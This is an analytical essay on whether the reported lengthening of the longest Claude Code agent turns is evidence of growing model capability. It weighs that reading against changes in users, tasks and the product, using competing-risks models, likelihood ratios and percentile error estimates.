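# Does a trend seen only in the longest AI agent runs show a trend in capability?

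## The Claude Code finding and the dispute over it

A coding agent is an AI system that uses tools on a computer to do programming work. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, it can open and change files, run commands, read the error messages and try again, for as many steps as the job takes. Claude Code is the coding agent of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. A user types an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to find out why a test fails, and Claude Code works on it until it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts. Each such stretch of work is a turn, and the time it takes is the turn duration.

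Most Claude Code turns last less than a minute. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the very longest turns grew much longer within about three months, while ordinary turns stayed roughly the same length. The models may have become more capable, or a few heavy users may have changed how they worked. Judging between these explanations requires some familiarity with percentiles and with the difference between what a model can do and what people let it do.

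In a hypothetical ranking of 10,000 turns from shortest to longest, the median, or 50th percentile, is the duration in the middle. The 99th percentile is the duration that 100 turns exceed, and the 99.9th percentile is the duration that only ten exceed. The longest turns, here roughly the top 1%, form the tail of the distribution. A percentile doesn't show how far the turns above it exceed it, so the 99.9th percentile would be the same whether the ten longest turns lasted 46 minutes or 46 hours each. Anthropic's study ranks turns, not people, so a single user can supply many of the longest ones.

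Capability is what a model can do successfully under stated conditions, whether or not anyone asks it to. Autonomy is how far an agent works without human direction in actual use. If one programmer approves every action before Claude Code carries it out, which is the default setting, and another turns on automatic approval, the same model has the same capability but works more autonomously for the second programmer. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separately from its capability and operating environment. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator at the lowest to observer at the highest. Anthropic attributes less of an agent's autonomy to the developer's choice, treating it as a joint result of the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's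 design. On either account, autonomy and capability can rise independently of each other.

### What Anthropic measured

The study, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, draws on millions of interactions from the company's public API, which customers use to build their own agents, and from Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into a continuous session, so it could study only single actions there. In Claude Code, it can follow a piece of work from start to finish. All the figures on turn duration therefore come from interactive Claude Code sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. Those sessions consist overwhelmingly of software engineering.

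Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working to when it stopped, either because it had finished, had a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the months of the study. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also relatively stable. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, a factor of at least 1.8. Anthropic dates this rise to between October 2025 and January 2026 in its text, but to between late September and early January in its chart caption. The chart shows a seven-day rolling average.

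A turn at the 99.9th percentile is sixty times as long as the median turn, and only one turn in a thousand is longer. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, a typical session had about four turns. At that rate, a thousand turns make up about 250 sessions, so if long turns were spread evenly across sessions, about one session in 250 would include a turn beyond the 99.9th percentile. They are very probably not spread evenly, since some people routinely hand over long jobs and others never do. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found a distribution with a similar general shape in separate Claude Code data, with a median of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes.

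Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy because several factors affect it, some in opposite directions. A more capable model may finish the same work sooner, which shortens turns. Subagents, which are additional copies of the agent that work on parts of a job at the same time, also shorten turns. More ambitious tasks lengthen them. The number of users was also growing fast, and the product was changing daily. The durations Anthropic observed reflect the combined effect of these factors. For example, if users began to set tasks with twice as much work and the agent worked twice as fast, turn durations would stay the same, although both the tasks and the agent had changed.

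Generation speed can change the figure even when the model stays the same. Anthropic mentions a fast mode for its Opus 4.6 model that generates output 2.5 times as quickly as the regular version. In that mode, a 40-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 16 minutes. Real turns also include time spent waiting for the user's own machine, for instance while a long set of tests runs, and a faster model would not shorten that wait.

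Anthropic also has an explanation for the flat median. New users are less experienced and less inclined to let the agent work on its own, so a product that gains users quickly keeps adding short turns to the data. This is plausible, and if it is right, stable lower percentiles don't show that nothing was changing. Individual users could have been moving towards longer turns throughout, with newcomers' short turns cancelling the effect in the total.

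### The decline after mid-January

The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat from mid-January, and elsewhere in the study Anthropic gives its value as about 42 minutes, some 7% below 45. Anthropic offers two hypotheses for the decline. One is that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and a larger, more varied set of sessions changed the distribution. The other is that people returned from the holidays and switched from hobby projects to work tasks with narrower limits. Anthropic thinks a combination of the two is most likely, together with factors it has not identified.

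Neither hypothesis involves the models becoming worse, though some users suspected that they had. In jbredeche's thread *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a discussion of the study on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter called keyle wrote that many people found the models worse than in December. Anthropic's hypotheses instead concern changes in the users and their work. If such changes can lower the 99.9th percentile while capability stays the same, similar changes can raise it. The holiday hypothesis may also explain part of the rise, because the curve peaked in early January, when, by Anthropic's account, many users may still have been busy with open-ended personal projects. Anthropic does not estimate how large that part is.

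Other people have seen a recovery in the chart after the dip. Latent Space's newsletter commentary, *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, describes a dip that coincided with the doubling of the user base and a rebound that came with the release of Opus 4.6. The Hacker News commenter esafak also described a downturn that lasted until "Opus was released", and said Anthropic had offered hypotheses for it without confirming them. Anthropic's text mentions the decline but not a rebound. The chart ends in February 2026, so a recovery after the release of Opus 4.6 would rest on very little data.

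Anthropic's follow-up study, published in June 2026, does not settle the matter because it does not extend the series of turn durations. It covered October 2025 to April 2026, but Anthropic counted actions instead of minutes, and an action may take a second or several minutes. Each user prompt set off about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. These counts also have a long tail, with about 2% of sessions averaging more than 100 actions per prompt and about one in 2,300 averaging more than 500. Anthropic presents the counts as a complement to the earlier measures of autonomy.

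### What Anthropic concluded

In the February study, Anthropic claimed less than its chart might suggest. It wrote that the increase was smooth across model releases, and that this suggests it "isn’t purely a result of increased capabilities". That wording allows for better models as one cause, along with the others Anthropic named: experienced users coming to trust the tool, more ambitious tasks, and improvements in the product. Anthropic did argue that the tail is the more revealing part of the data, because the longest turns reflect the most ambitious uses and indicate where autonomy is heading, but it did not present the curve as a measurement of capability.

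From the same material, the paper inferred what it calls a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It also drew on the company's internal use of Claude Code, where success on hard tasks rose as human interventions fell. Turn durations are at most evidence of how much autonomy people allow. Showing an overhang also requires separate evidence of what the models can do.

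Anthropic points to the research organisation METR, which estimates a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a given success rate. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. Anthropic itself warns that this figure and Claude Code's 42 minutes measure different things. The five hours are how long the task would take a person, and the 42 minutes are how long the agent ran, so comparing them doesn't show that the agent used only a small fraction of what the model could manage. To take an invented example, if an agent finished a programmer's five-hour job in 20 minutes, that 20-minute turn would already use the model's whole measured time horizon. The test conditions also differ, since METR's models work without human interaction and nothing real depends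 on the outcome, whereas Claude Code pauses for questions and its users interrupt.

Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across the two metrics. But in the main text it concludes that capability evaluations and usage data together suggest that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That conclusion depends on the reasoning Anthropic says it does not attempt. The overhang may well exist, but the difference between 42 minutes and five hours does not measure it.

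An overhang would also weaken the curve as evidence of growing capability. If the models of October 2025 could already do much more than people asked of them, users could hand over longer and longer jobs for months, and the longest turns would lengthen without any improvement in the model. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's inference therefore has less reason to read the doubling as progress in the models, because that reading assumes the longest turns were limited by what the models could do.

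Coverage of the finding did not always include these qualifications. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, in The Decoder, includes the percentile, the stable median and the remark about model releases. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with* reports that Claude Code works autonomously for over 45 minutes, up from under 25, but does not indicate that the figures describe one turn in a thousand. A reader could easily take 45 minutes for the normal length of a run. Anthropic made this mistake easy by stating in its heading that Claude Code is working autonomously for longer and limiting the claim to the longest runs only in the text below. Latent Space described the study as Anthropic's "own version of the METR data" and its trend as directionally similar to METR's. It explains that the units differ, but still compares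 a usage statistic with a test of ability.

### The objection on Hacker News

The most pointed criticism came from louiereederson, a commenter in jbredeche's thread. He called it problematic to judge autonomy by the extreme tail of usage and asked whether the figure measures capability or "just how extreme users use Claude". He pointed to the appendix where Anthropic plots the lower percentiles and said the lack of a clear trend there made the result more suspect. Because the user base had grown so much, he suggested that Anthropic show the percentiles by cohort, with separate figures for groups of users who started in the same period.

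He wrote of the 99.9th percentile of users, but Anthropic's figure is for turns. If anything, this correction strengthens his point. The top thousandth of a million turns is a thousand turns, and the percentile would be the same whether they came from a thousand people or from fifty. His proposal is also reasonable. The published curve pools all interactive use, so a change in who the users are looks the same as a change in what each of them does. He went too far when he added that the study made him question METR's work as well. METR sets its own tasks and scores the results, which a change in how customers use Claude Code cannot affect.

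Nobody in the thread answered louiereederson on these points, but two replies to other commenters bear on them. dmbche had accused Anthropic of cherry-picking, arguing that the window was short and that nobody had shown that the duration of the longest 0.1% of turns is a proxy for autonomy. bpodgursky replied that most tasks do not take long. He sometimes had tasks of 30 to 45 minutes, but the great majority of his use was quick questions and tiny fixes, whose running time depends on the task, not the model's ability.

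This is a good answer to the complaint that the lower percentiles show no trend. If a model could already correct a typing error in October, a better model in January still has only a typing error to correct, so we would expect a flat median whether or not capability rose. But this doesn't make long turns a good way to detect improvement in the model, since their length depends just as much on what people choose to hand over. "Nearly every percentile below the 99th" also includes more than trivial requests. By the upper nineties the turns are no longer quick questions, so the argument has less force there.

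The other reply, from dcre, concerned speed. The commenter Havoc had rejected minutes as a unit because a very small computer might need six hours for a job that fast specialised hardware does in 20 seconds. dcre answered that recent Claude models generate text at similar speeds, and that correcting for speed would not be enough anyway, since a smarter model can reach the same result with less text. He also defended the 99.9th percentile as a considered choice, writing that it gives a combined picture of the model, the software around it, the choice of task, and the user's experience and trust.

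That is close to Anthropic's own view, and it is a fair defence of the percentile as an indicator of autonomy in use. It does not justify treating the percentile as a measure of capability, because the percentile combines five influences and can double when any one of them changes. He offers no evidence for his claim about similar speeds, and the fast mode of Opus 4.6 shows that speed can vary even within a single model.

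Claude models may well have improved between October 2025 and January 2026, and tests of ability can establish that without any usage data. The dispute is over whether the usage data add any evidence of improvement. Over that period, the duration exceeded by one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly level. One explanation is that the models could successfully do things in January that they could not do in October under the same conditions. Another is that the models' ability stayed much the same while the users, their tasks, their trust and skill, or the product changed. The question is how much more likely the first explanation is than the second, given these data.

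## What a rise in capability would look like at each percentile

An observation is evidence for a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A wet street in the morning is evidence of rain overnight, but not if a cleaning truck sprays the street before dawn every day, because the street would be wet either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives the general rule that evidence supports whichever of two incompatible hypotheses made it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. A rise in the 99.9th percentile of turn duration is therefore evidence of growing capability only to the extent that the rise would have been less likely if capability had not grown. To estimate that, we need some idea of how growing capability would affect both the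 long turns and the ordinary ones, which barely changed.

### What one long run can establish

If Claude Code works for 45 minutes on a single instruction, someone might cite that run to show that runs of this length occur, that models can do work of this length, or that their ability to do such work is growing. The recorded duration is enough to support the first claim.

Showing that models can do such work requires checking whether the work succeeded and how often similar attempts succeed. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), for example, groups tasks by complexity, computes an agent's success rate in each group, and finds the highest complexity at which that rate clears a chosen threshold. The paper calls this the agent's autonomy level, but it measures capability, because it marks the hardest work the agent completes with acceptable reliability. Turn durations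 include no success rate or threshold, so a 45-minute turn counts the same whether the agent rebuilt a billing system or kept making and undoing the same mistake. In the Hacker News thread on Anthropic's study, a commenter called visarga similarly proposed measuring the greatest complexity a model can handle without failing.

Showing that capability is growing requires comparing two dates under the same conditions, including the same time limit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, tested six models under different time limits. Every model scored higher with more time, and the models' ranking changed with the limit. Even agents that never ran out of time sometimes performed differently under a longer limit. So if users let Claude Code run longer in January than in October, an unchanged model might well have got further with their work.

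### Three limits on a turn

In a simple model, a turn ends when the task is done, when the model can go no further without help, or when the user stops it, whichever comes first. We can call these three times the task length, the model's endurance and the user's patience. If the task would take 30 minutes, the model could keep going for 50, and the user would stop it after 20, the turn lasts 20 minutes.

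Statisticians call this a competing-risks model. *Competing Risks*, Lindqvist's 2006 review of the field, traces it to Bernoulli's attempt in 1760 to separate smallpox deaths from deaths from other causes. Each cause has a latent time, the time at which it would have struck if it had been the only cause, and we observe only the shortest of these times.

For a worked example, let S(t) be the share of tasks that take longer than t minutes, with

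S(t) = (1 + t/1.277)^(−1.5).

Half of all tasks then take less than 45 seconds, but the tail is heavy: among long tasks, doubling the length cuts the share that exceed it only to about 35%. Endurance and patience can be merged, for now, into a combined limit, which is whichever of the two is shorter. Let the combined limit be exponential with a mean of 10.5 minutes. An exponential limit has no memory, so a turn that is still running has the same chance of hitting it in the next minute, here about 9%, however long it has already run. If the limit is independent of the task length, the share of turns longer than t minutes is the product

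(1 + t/1.277)^(−1.5) × e^(−t/10.5).

At 25 minutes, the two factors are about 0.0107 and 0.0925. Their product is almost exactly 0.001, so the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes. The median is 40 seconds. These numbers are illustrative and were chosen to be close to the values Anthropic reported for autumn 2025.

The table shows what happens when the mean of the combined limit doubles to 21 minutes while the tasks stay the same. It also shows a larger rise in the limit, and a case with a few very long turns and no change in the limit.

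| Percentile | Mean limit 10.5 min | Mean limit 21 min | Mean limit 29.6 min | Mean limit 10.5 min, 94 in 100,000 turns replaced by very long ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 40 s | 42 s | 43 s | 40 s |
| 95th | 5.4 min | 6.4 min | 6.8 min | 5.5 min |
| 99th | 11.8 min | 15.5 min | 17.3 min | 12.2 min |
| 99.9th | 25 min | 37.5 min | 45 min | 45 min |

Doubling the limit raises the median by 6%, the 95th percentile by 19%, the 99th by 32% and the 99.9th by 50%. The effect grows towards the tail because the limit rarely matters early in a turn. A turn still running after 40 seconds is about eight times as likely to finish its task in the next moment as to hit the limit. After 25 minutes, it is about 1.7 times as likely to hit the limit as to finish. About 14% of all turns end at the limit before the doubling, and 8% after it.

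### How much the lower percentiles should move

For the median, the example supports bpodgursky's point that most tasks are short. Even if a better model caused the whole change in the limit, the median would move by only two seconds, too little to distinguish from its ordinary fluctuations. A flat median is therefore weak evidence against a rise in capability.

The higher percentiles are more informative. For the 99.9th percentile to rise from 25 to 45 minutes, the mean of the combined limit would have to almost triple, to 29.6 minutes. That would also raise the 99th percentile by almost half and the 95th by a quarter. If users instead replaced 94 in every 100,000 ordinary turns with turns of more than 45 minutes, the 99.9th percentile would also reach 45 minutes, but the 99th would rise by only 4% and the 95th by 1%. A broad improvement should therefore raise the 95th and 99th percentiles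 noticeably, while a rise at the 99.9th alone suggests a change in a small group of turns or users.

It is less clear which of these patterns Claude Code showed. Anthropic wrote that nearly every percentile below the 99th had remained relatively stable, but that doesn't tell us whether the 99th changed, and "relatively stable" is imprecise. Anthropic described the median as fluctuating only slightly, although the top of its range was 38% above the bottom. By that standard, a 95th percentile that rose gradually by a quarter over three months might also count as stable. The test needs the actual values at the 95th and 99th percentiles, and Anthropic's plots of the other percentiles are a better place to look for them than its summary.

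The expected size of the trace also depends on the exponential limit, an assumption that has some support from a debate about how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fit a constant failure rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. On that account, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks, because it has to get through the first hour and then the second. Ord attributed this to long tasks consisting of many subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task.

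In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard rates for AI agents decline as a task goes on*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose second parameter sets whether the failure rate rises or falls. The fit suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

That conclusion may not hold either. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling curve of this kind can arise even when the failure rate within every task is constant or rising. This happens because an agent fails early on tasks it finds hard for their length. Its successes on long tasks therefore come mostly from easier ones, and the average failure rate falls even though the rate within each task does not. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao's remedy was to measure how often two runs of the same task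 both succeed, since that depends on how much tasks differ.

Applied to METR's data, the method gave no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, it pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in METR's earlier data release. In the later release, it pointed to a rising rate for three of the five strong models that allowed the same comparison, and for none when he kept only tasks whose human times came from actual trials. He also had to assume, among other things, that runs of the same task are independent, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

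These studies measure tasks in human time, while the limit in the example is in clock time, so they can suggest how the chance of hitting the limit changes during a run but can't establish it. Suppose again that a longer limit alone lifts the 99.9th percentile from 25 to 45 minutes. The 95th percentile then rises by about 12% if the chance of hitting the limit grows in proportion to the time already run, by 26% if the chance is constant, and by about 37% if it falls with a Weibull shape of 0.6, the lowest that Hamilton found for state-of-the-art models. A flat 95th percentile counts against a broad rise in the limit in all three cases, but how strongly depends on how that chance changes during a run, which nobody has measured for Claude Code.

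### Endurance or patience

The combined limit used so far covers both the model's endurance and the users' patience. If the two are independent and each is exponentially distributed, their rates add. A mean endurance of 84 minutes and a mean patience of 12 minutes give a combined rate of 1/84 + 1/12 = 1/10.5 per minute, or a mean of 10.5 minutes. The table's starting point could therefore describe a model and users with those means.

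If users' patience then rises from 12 to 28 minutes while the model's endurance stays at 84, the combined limit doubles to 21 minutes, because 1/84 + 1/28 = 1/21. The same doubling occurs if users' patience stays at 84 minutes and the model's endurance rises from 12 to 28. Every percentile is the same in both cases, before and after the change, so the percentiles can't show whether the model or its users changed. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More data would not solve it, since millions of further turns would only measure the same percentiles more precisely.

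Recording why each turn ended would distinguish the two explanations, provided that users' patience and the model's endurance are independent. On tasks too long to finish, seven out of eight stops would come from users under the first explanation and from the model under the second.

The limits are probably not independent, and the log can't be used to check whether they are. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that for any pattern of times and causes, a model with independent limits can reproduce it exactly, even if the real limits depend on each other. A good fit is therefore not evidence of independence. In the paper's example, an animal would have a 37% chance of surviving to age 10 if only one disease existed, but an analyst who wrongly assumes independence would estimate that chance at about 0.2%.

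The error can also be in the opposite direction. Lindqvist describes a case, from Bedford and Meilijson, in which two causes each occur at a constant observed rate and one of them is known to have an exponential latent time. The true rate for that cause can then be anything from its observed rate up to, but not including, the sum of both rates. In the first story, with tasks too long to finish, the model's mean endurance could therefore be anything above 10.5 minutes and up to 84. An analyst who assumes independence gets 84, the most favourable value. The mean would be near 10.5 if users watched closely and stepped in just before the model would have got stuck.

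How long some users let an agent run depends on how long it can work well. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In many of these cases the user stopped the agent because of how it was doing.

Claude's own decisions to stop are just as hard to interpret. Its most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% of cases it was to ask for missing credentials or access. Stopping for missing credentials doesn't show that a model has reached the limit of its ability. A better model might also ask sooner when an instruction is ambiguous, which would shorten its turns.

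*The Identifiability of the Competing Risks Model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) shows that the hidden times can be identified without assuming they are independent, if observed characteristics shift the separate risks by different amounts and vary widely enough. For coding agents, such characteristics might include the model version or the user's experience. They would have to come from records about the turns, since a table of percentiles does not contain them.

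### The tail as a lower bound

A turn ends at the first of its limits, so a 45-minute turn shows that the model could keep going for at least 45 minutes on that job. If someone checks the result and finds it correct, the turn also shows that the model could do that piece of work, though it might have been able to do much more. Without that check, the turn shows only that the model kept running. The longest turns therefore give at most a lower bound on ability.

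A lower bound can rise while the quantity it bounds stays the same. Suppose a model could work productively for three hours on suitable jobs in both October and January, but the longest jobs people gave it took 25 minutes in October and 45 in January. The lower bound from those jobs would have nearly doubled, although the model's ability had not changed. The bound would have risen just as much if an update in between had cut that ability to two hours.

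The opposite error is to miss a real rise in capability because the longest turns barely lengthen. In the earlier example, the model has an endurance of 84 minutes and users have a patience of 12. If the model's endurance doubles to 168 minutes, the mean of the combined limit rises only from 10.5 to 11.2 minutes, and the 99.9th percentile from 25 to about 26. When users end most long runs, even a large improvement in the model barely changes turn durations. Claude Code would be in this situation if it has the kind of deployment overhang that Anthropic infers.

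### How far the rise should move an opinion

To apply the rule about evidence to Claude Code, we need to know how probable a near-doubling at the 99.9th percentile was if capability was growing over those three months, and how probable it was if capability was not growing. Neither hypothesis makes the near-doubling certain or impossible, and Titelbaum (2024) notes that even well-defined scientific hypotheses often give an outcome some intermediate chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia article adds that some hypotheses are composite, meaning that they cover many more specific ones. "Capability was growing" is composite. If the model's endurance tripled, a near-doubling at the 99.9th percentile would be fairly likely, but if endurance rose by 5%, a near-doubling would be hardly more likely than with no rise. The probability under the broad hypothesis therefore depends on how much weight we give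 to each size of improvement.

The hypothesis that capability was not growing also covers several possibilities. Changes in users, tasks or the product could have lengthened the longest turns without any improvement in the model, so the probability of seeing the rise if capability was not growing cannot be very small.

Statisticians known as likelihoodists would decline to put numbers on such vague hypotheses, and the schools of Fisher and of Neyman and Pearson reject the rule itself. As an illustration, though, suppose the probability of the rise is 0.6 if capability was growing and 0.4 if it was not, a ratio of 1.5. Someone who began with even odds that capability was growing would multiply them by 1.5 and arrive at three to two, or 60%. Someone already 80% confident because of benchmark results would move to 86%, and a sceptic at 20% would move to 27%. Only the ratio matters, so probabilities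 of 0.06 and 0.04 would have the same effect.

The lower percentiles are further evidence. Suppose the 95th percentile is flat and that, given the rise at the 99.9th, the probability of a flat 95th is 0.3 if capability was growing and 0.6 if it was not. This halves the odds that capability was growing from 3:2 to 3:4, so the person who began at 50% and had moved up to 60% would come down to 43%.

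## Checking the percentile: sampling error, cut-off and time window

Any argument based on the rise from 25 to 45 minutes assumes that both values are accurate and that nobody picked them because they looked striking. A 99.9th percentile is calculated from a small number of long turns, and its value depends on what the analyst ranks and how many people supplied those turns. How the analyst chose the percentile and the dates also affects what it means.

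### What the percentile ranks

Suppose 500 developers each start 200 turns in a working week, or 100,000 in total. Five of them like to hand over long jobs, and one in ten of their turns lasts more than 25 minutes. The other 495 have no turns that long. The five have 20 long turns each, or 100 together, which is 0.1% of all turns. If every session has four turns and at most one long one, 0.4% of sessions include a long turn. The five developers with long turns are 1% of all developers. In this example, 25 minutes is therefore the 99.9th percentile of turns, but the 99.6th percentile of sessions and the 99th percentile of users when each is ranked by its longest turn.

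Published figures don't always make the unit clear. One Jellyfish Research chart caption gives 94 minutes as the 99.9th percentile of session duration, but the company's definitions and its chart over time refer to turns. The values in that chart are similar, so the 94 minutes probably describe turns. SyFI's Trace Atlas, a public collection of records from Claude and from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, is clearer. It defines a request as everything from one user input to the agent's final response, and notes that a session often includes several requests.

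*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) ranks people by how long their Codex agents run in a day. The OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, while the median employee had 2.5 hours on the day reported. The total can exceed 24 hours because it includes turns that run at the same time, so 71 hours equals about three agents running all day. We can infer little from it about the length of any single turn, since a thousand turns of just over four minutes would give the same total. The 99th percentile had grown by nearly 88% since early April 2026, which resembles the Claude Code finding. At OpenAI, however, the lower percentiles grew proportionally faster, so the growth was not confined to the heaviest users.

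When an analyst ranks individual turns, heavy users count for more because they contribute more turns. Jellyfish's *Is "tokenmaxxing" cost effective?* covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies. The developer at the 90th percentile used about 380 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) a month, and the median developer used about 51 million. Gergely reports a similar gap in *The Pulse* among users of the AI code editor Cursor, with close to 9,000 generated lines a week at the 90th percentile and about 700 at the median. Neither source counts long turns, but differences this large make it unlikely that long turns are spread evenly across users.

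### The error of an extreme percentile

For n independent turns, the standard error of a percentile is approximately

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n) / f(Q),

where p is the percentile's rank as a fraction (0.999 here), Q is its value in minutes, and f(Q) is the density of turns around that value. Very few turns last close to 25 minutes, so f(Q) is small and the error is large.

The formula becomes simpler if the tail follows a power law, meaning that the share of turns longer than x minutes falls in proportion to x^(−a). The number a is the tail index. The density at Q is then a(1 − p)/Q, and the error as a fraction of Q is

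relative error = (1/a) × sqrt(p / ((1 − p)n)).

The number of turns beyond the percentile is (1 − p)n. With 100,000 turns it is 100, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10% by chance. Dividing that 10% by a gives the percentage error in the number of minutes.

Two published percentiles give a rough estimate of the power-law index a. In Jellyfish Research's data, the 99th percentile is 27 minutes and the 99.9th is 94 minutes. Turns longer than 94 minutes are therefore a tenth as common as turns longer than 27 minutes, which gives a = ln(10)/ln(94/27) ≈ 1.85. The same calculation between the 95th percentile, at 8 minutes, and the 99th gives only 1.32, so a single power law does not fit the whole upper range. These turns come from companies that use Jellyfish, and Anthropic's data may have a different index.

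With a = 1.85, the 99.9th percentile has a relative error of about 1.7% for a million turns and 5.4% for 100,000. An 80% rise would be far larger than either error. But the formula assumes that every turn is an independent draw, and turns from the same person are not independent.

### When a few people supply the long turns

In the example, if one of the five developers goes on holiday, 20 of the 100 long turns disappear at once. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a standard correction for averages of such clustered data. The variance grows by the factor

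1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of observations per user and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between users. We can apply it to the yes-or-no question of whether a turn lasts more than 25 minutes. In the example, ρ is about 0.1 and m is 200, so the factor is about 21. Counting five people in place of 100 long turns gives almost the same answer, a factor of 20. A twentyfold cut reduces 100,000 turns to an effective sample of 5,000, and the error rises from 5.4% to about 24%.

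The factor of twenty is an assumption, but a realistic one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics*, studied how long pages take to load on LinkedIn, where one member's pages tend to be all fast or all slow. Treating page loads as independent made the standard error of a percentile too small by a median of 74%. The true error was almost four times the calculated one, equivalent to having a sample about one-fifteenth the size. A test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so 61% of the time. They studied the 50th and 90th percentiles, so the factor could be quite different for the 99.9th.

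A single error figure also hides how lopsided the uncertainty is. Deng and colleagues calculate a margin of error for the percentile's rank, then find the durations at both ends of that range. For an effective sample of 5,000, the 95% range runs from about the 99.81st percentile to the 99.99th. The table converts such ranges into minutes for a measured 99.9th percentile of 25 minutes and a tail index of 1.85.

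| Turns recorded | Effective sample | Relative error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.7% | 24.2 to 25.9 min |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 7.6% | 21.9 to 29.8 min |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 5.4% | 22.7 to 28.1 min |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 24% | 18 to 77 min |

In the last row, 45 minutes is well inside the interval. At a company with 500 developers, the 99.9th percentile could nearly double from one week to another without any lasting change.

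Claude Code is much larger. Anthropic does not give the number of turns behind its chart, but its June study alone sampled sessions from about 235,000 people, so the product very probably handles millions of turns a week. With 10 million turns, and an effective sample twenty times smaller because of clustering, the error would be about 2.4%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in Anthropic's chart, unless the long turns came from an extremely small group. Even a precisely measured rise can come from a small minority of users, so clustering still affects how the rise should be interpreted.

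### Counting long turns instead

The rise is easier to interpret as a change in the exceedance share, the fraction of turns longer than a fixed length. When the 99.9th percentile was 25 minutes, 0.1% of turns lasted longer than that. If the tail index is 1.85 and the shape of the tail stayed the same, the share over 25 minutes when the percentile reached 45 was

0.1% × (45/25)^1.85 ≈ 0.3%.

About two more turns in every thousand then ran past 25 minutes, and 997 still did not. "Nearly doubled" accurately describes the percentile, but it doesn't show how small a share of all use had changed.

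Unlike percentiles, shares can also be combined across groups of users. The overall share of turns over 25 minutes is the average of each group's share, weighted by its number of turns, so an analyst can work out how much each group contributed to a rise. Among the 500 developers, raising the share to 0.3% would take ten more people with the same habits as the original five.

Converting a percentile into a number of long turns depends on the shape of the tail, so it is better to count the long turns directly. In the earlier model with a combined limit on turn length, two changes would each raise the 99.9th percentile to 45 minutes. Lengthening the limit for every turn would raise the share of turns over 25 minutes to 0.46%, while replacing 94 in every 100,000 turns with very long ones would raise it to only 0.19%. The first change adds nearly four times as many turns over 25 minutes as the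 second.

### Percentiles and records

The longest turn of the week is a worse measure than the 99.9th percentile because it tends to grow with the number of turns, n, even if nothing else changes. Each additional turn is another chance to set a record. With a power-law tail, the maximum grows in proportion to n^(1/a), which at a = 1.85 means about 45% for each doubling of n. If the tail in the example kept the same form indefinitely, the longest of 100,000 turns would typically last about six hours and the longest of 200,000 about nine, while the 99.9th percentile would be 25 minutes in both cases. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a chart of weekly records could have risen steeply without any change in the models or in users' habits.

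Some measures reported as shares behave like maxima. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request for a very large task had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. They call a task very large if they estimate that an experienced person would need more than eight hours to do it. A user counts if their largest request passes that threshold, so people who make more requests are more likely to count. If one request in a thousand is that large, someone with ten requests has a 1% chance of counting, and someone with a hundred has a 9.5% chance. Almost all of the rise could therefore come from people making ten times as many requests of the same kind.

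Usage probably did not grow that much. Among individual users, the 99th percentile of daily running time rose by about 50% over the study period, which suggests that larger requests account for much of the increase. The fraction of requests that exceed eight hours would measure that change more directly.

### The charge of cherry-picking

In the Hacker News thread on Anthropic's study, dmbche called the figure "fishing for some data that seems good", and louiereederson called it data mining. Their worry is that anyone who examines enough numbers will find one that rises by chance. With ten independent series and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the risk of at least one false alarm is 40%. Percentiles of the same distribution tend to move together, so the risk when choosing among ten of them is smaller, but still more than 5%.

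Anthropic has a good reply to part of this charge, because its interest in the most ambitious uses gave it a reason to look at the tail whatever the data showed, and it published the other percentiles in an appendix. However, that interest would justify the 99th or the 99.99th percentile just as well, and Anthropic does not say in its post whether it chose the 99.9th before looking at the results.

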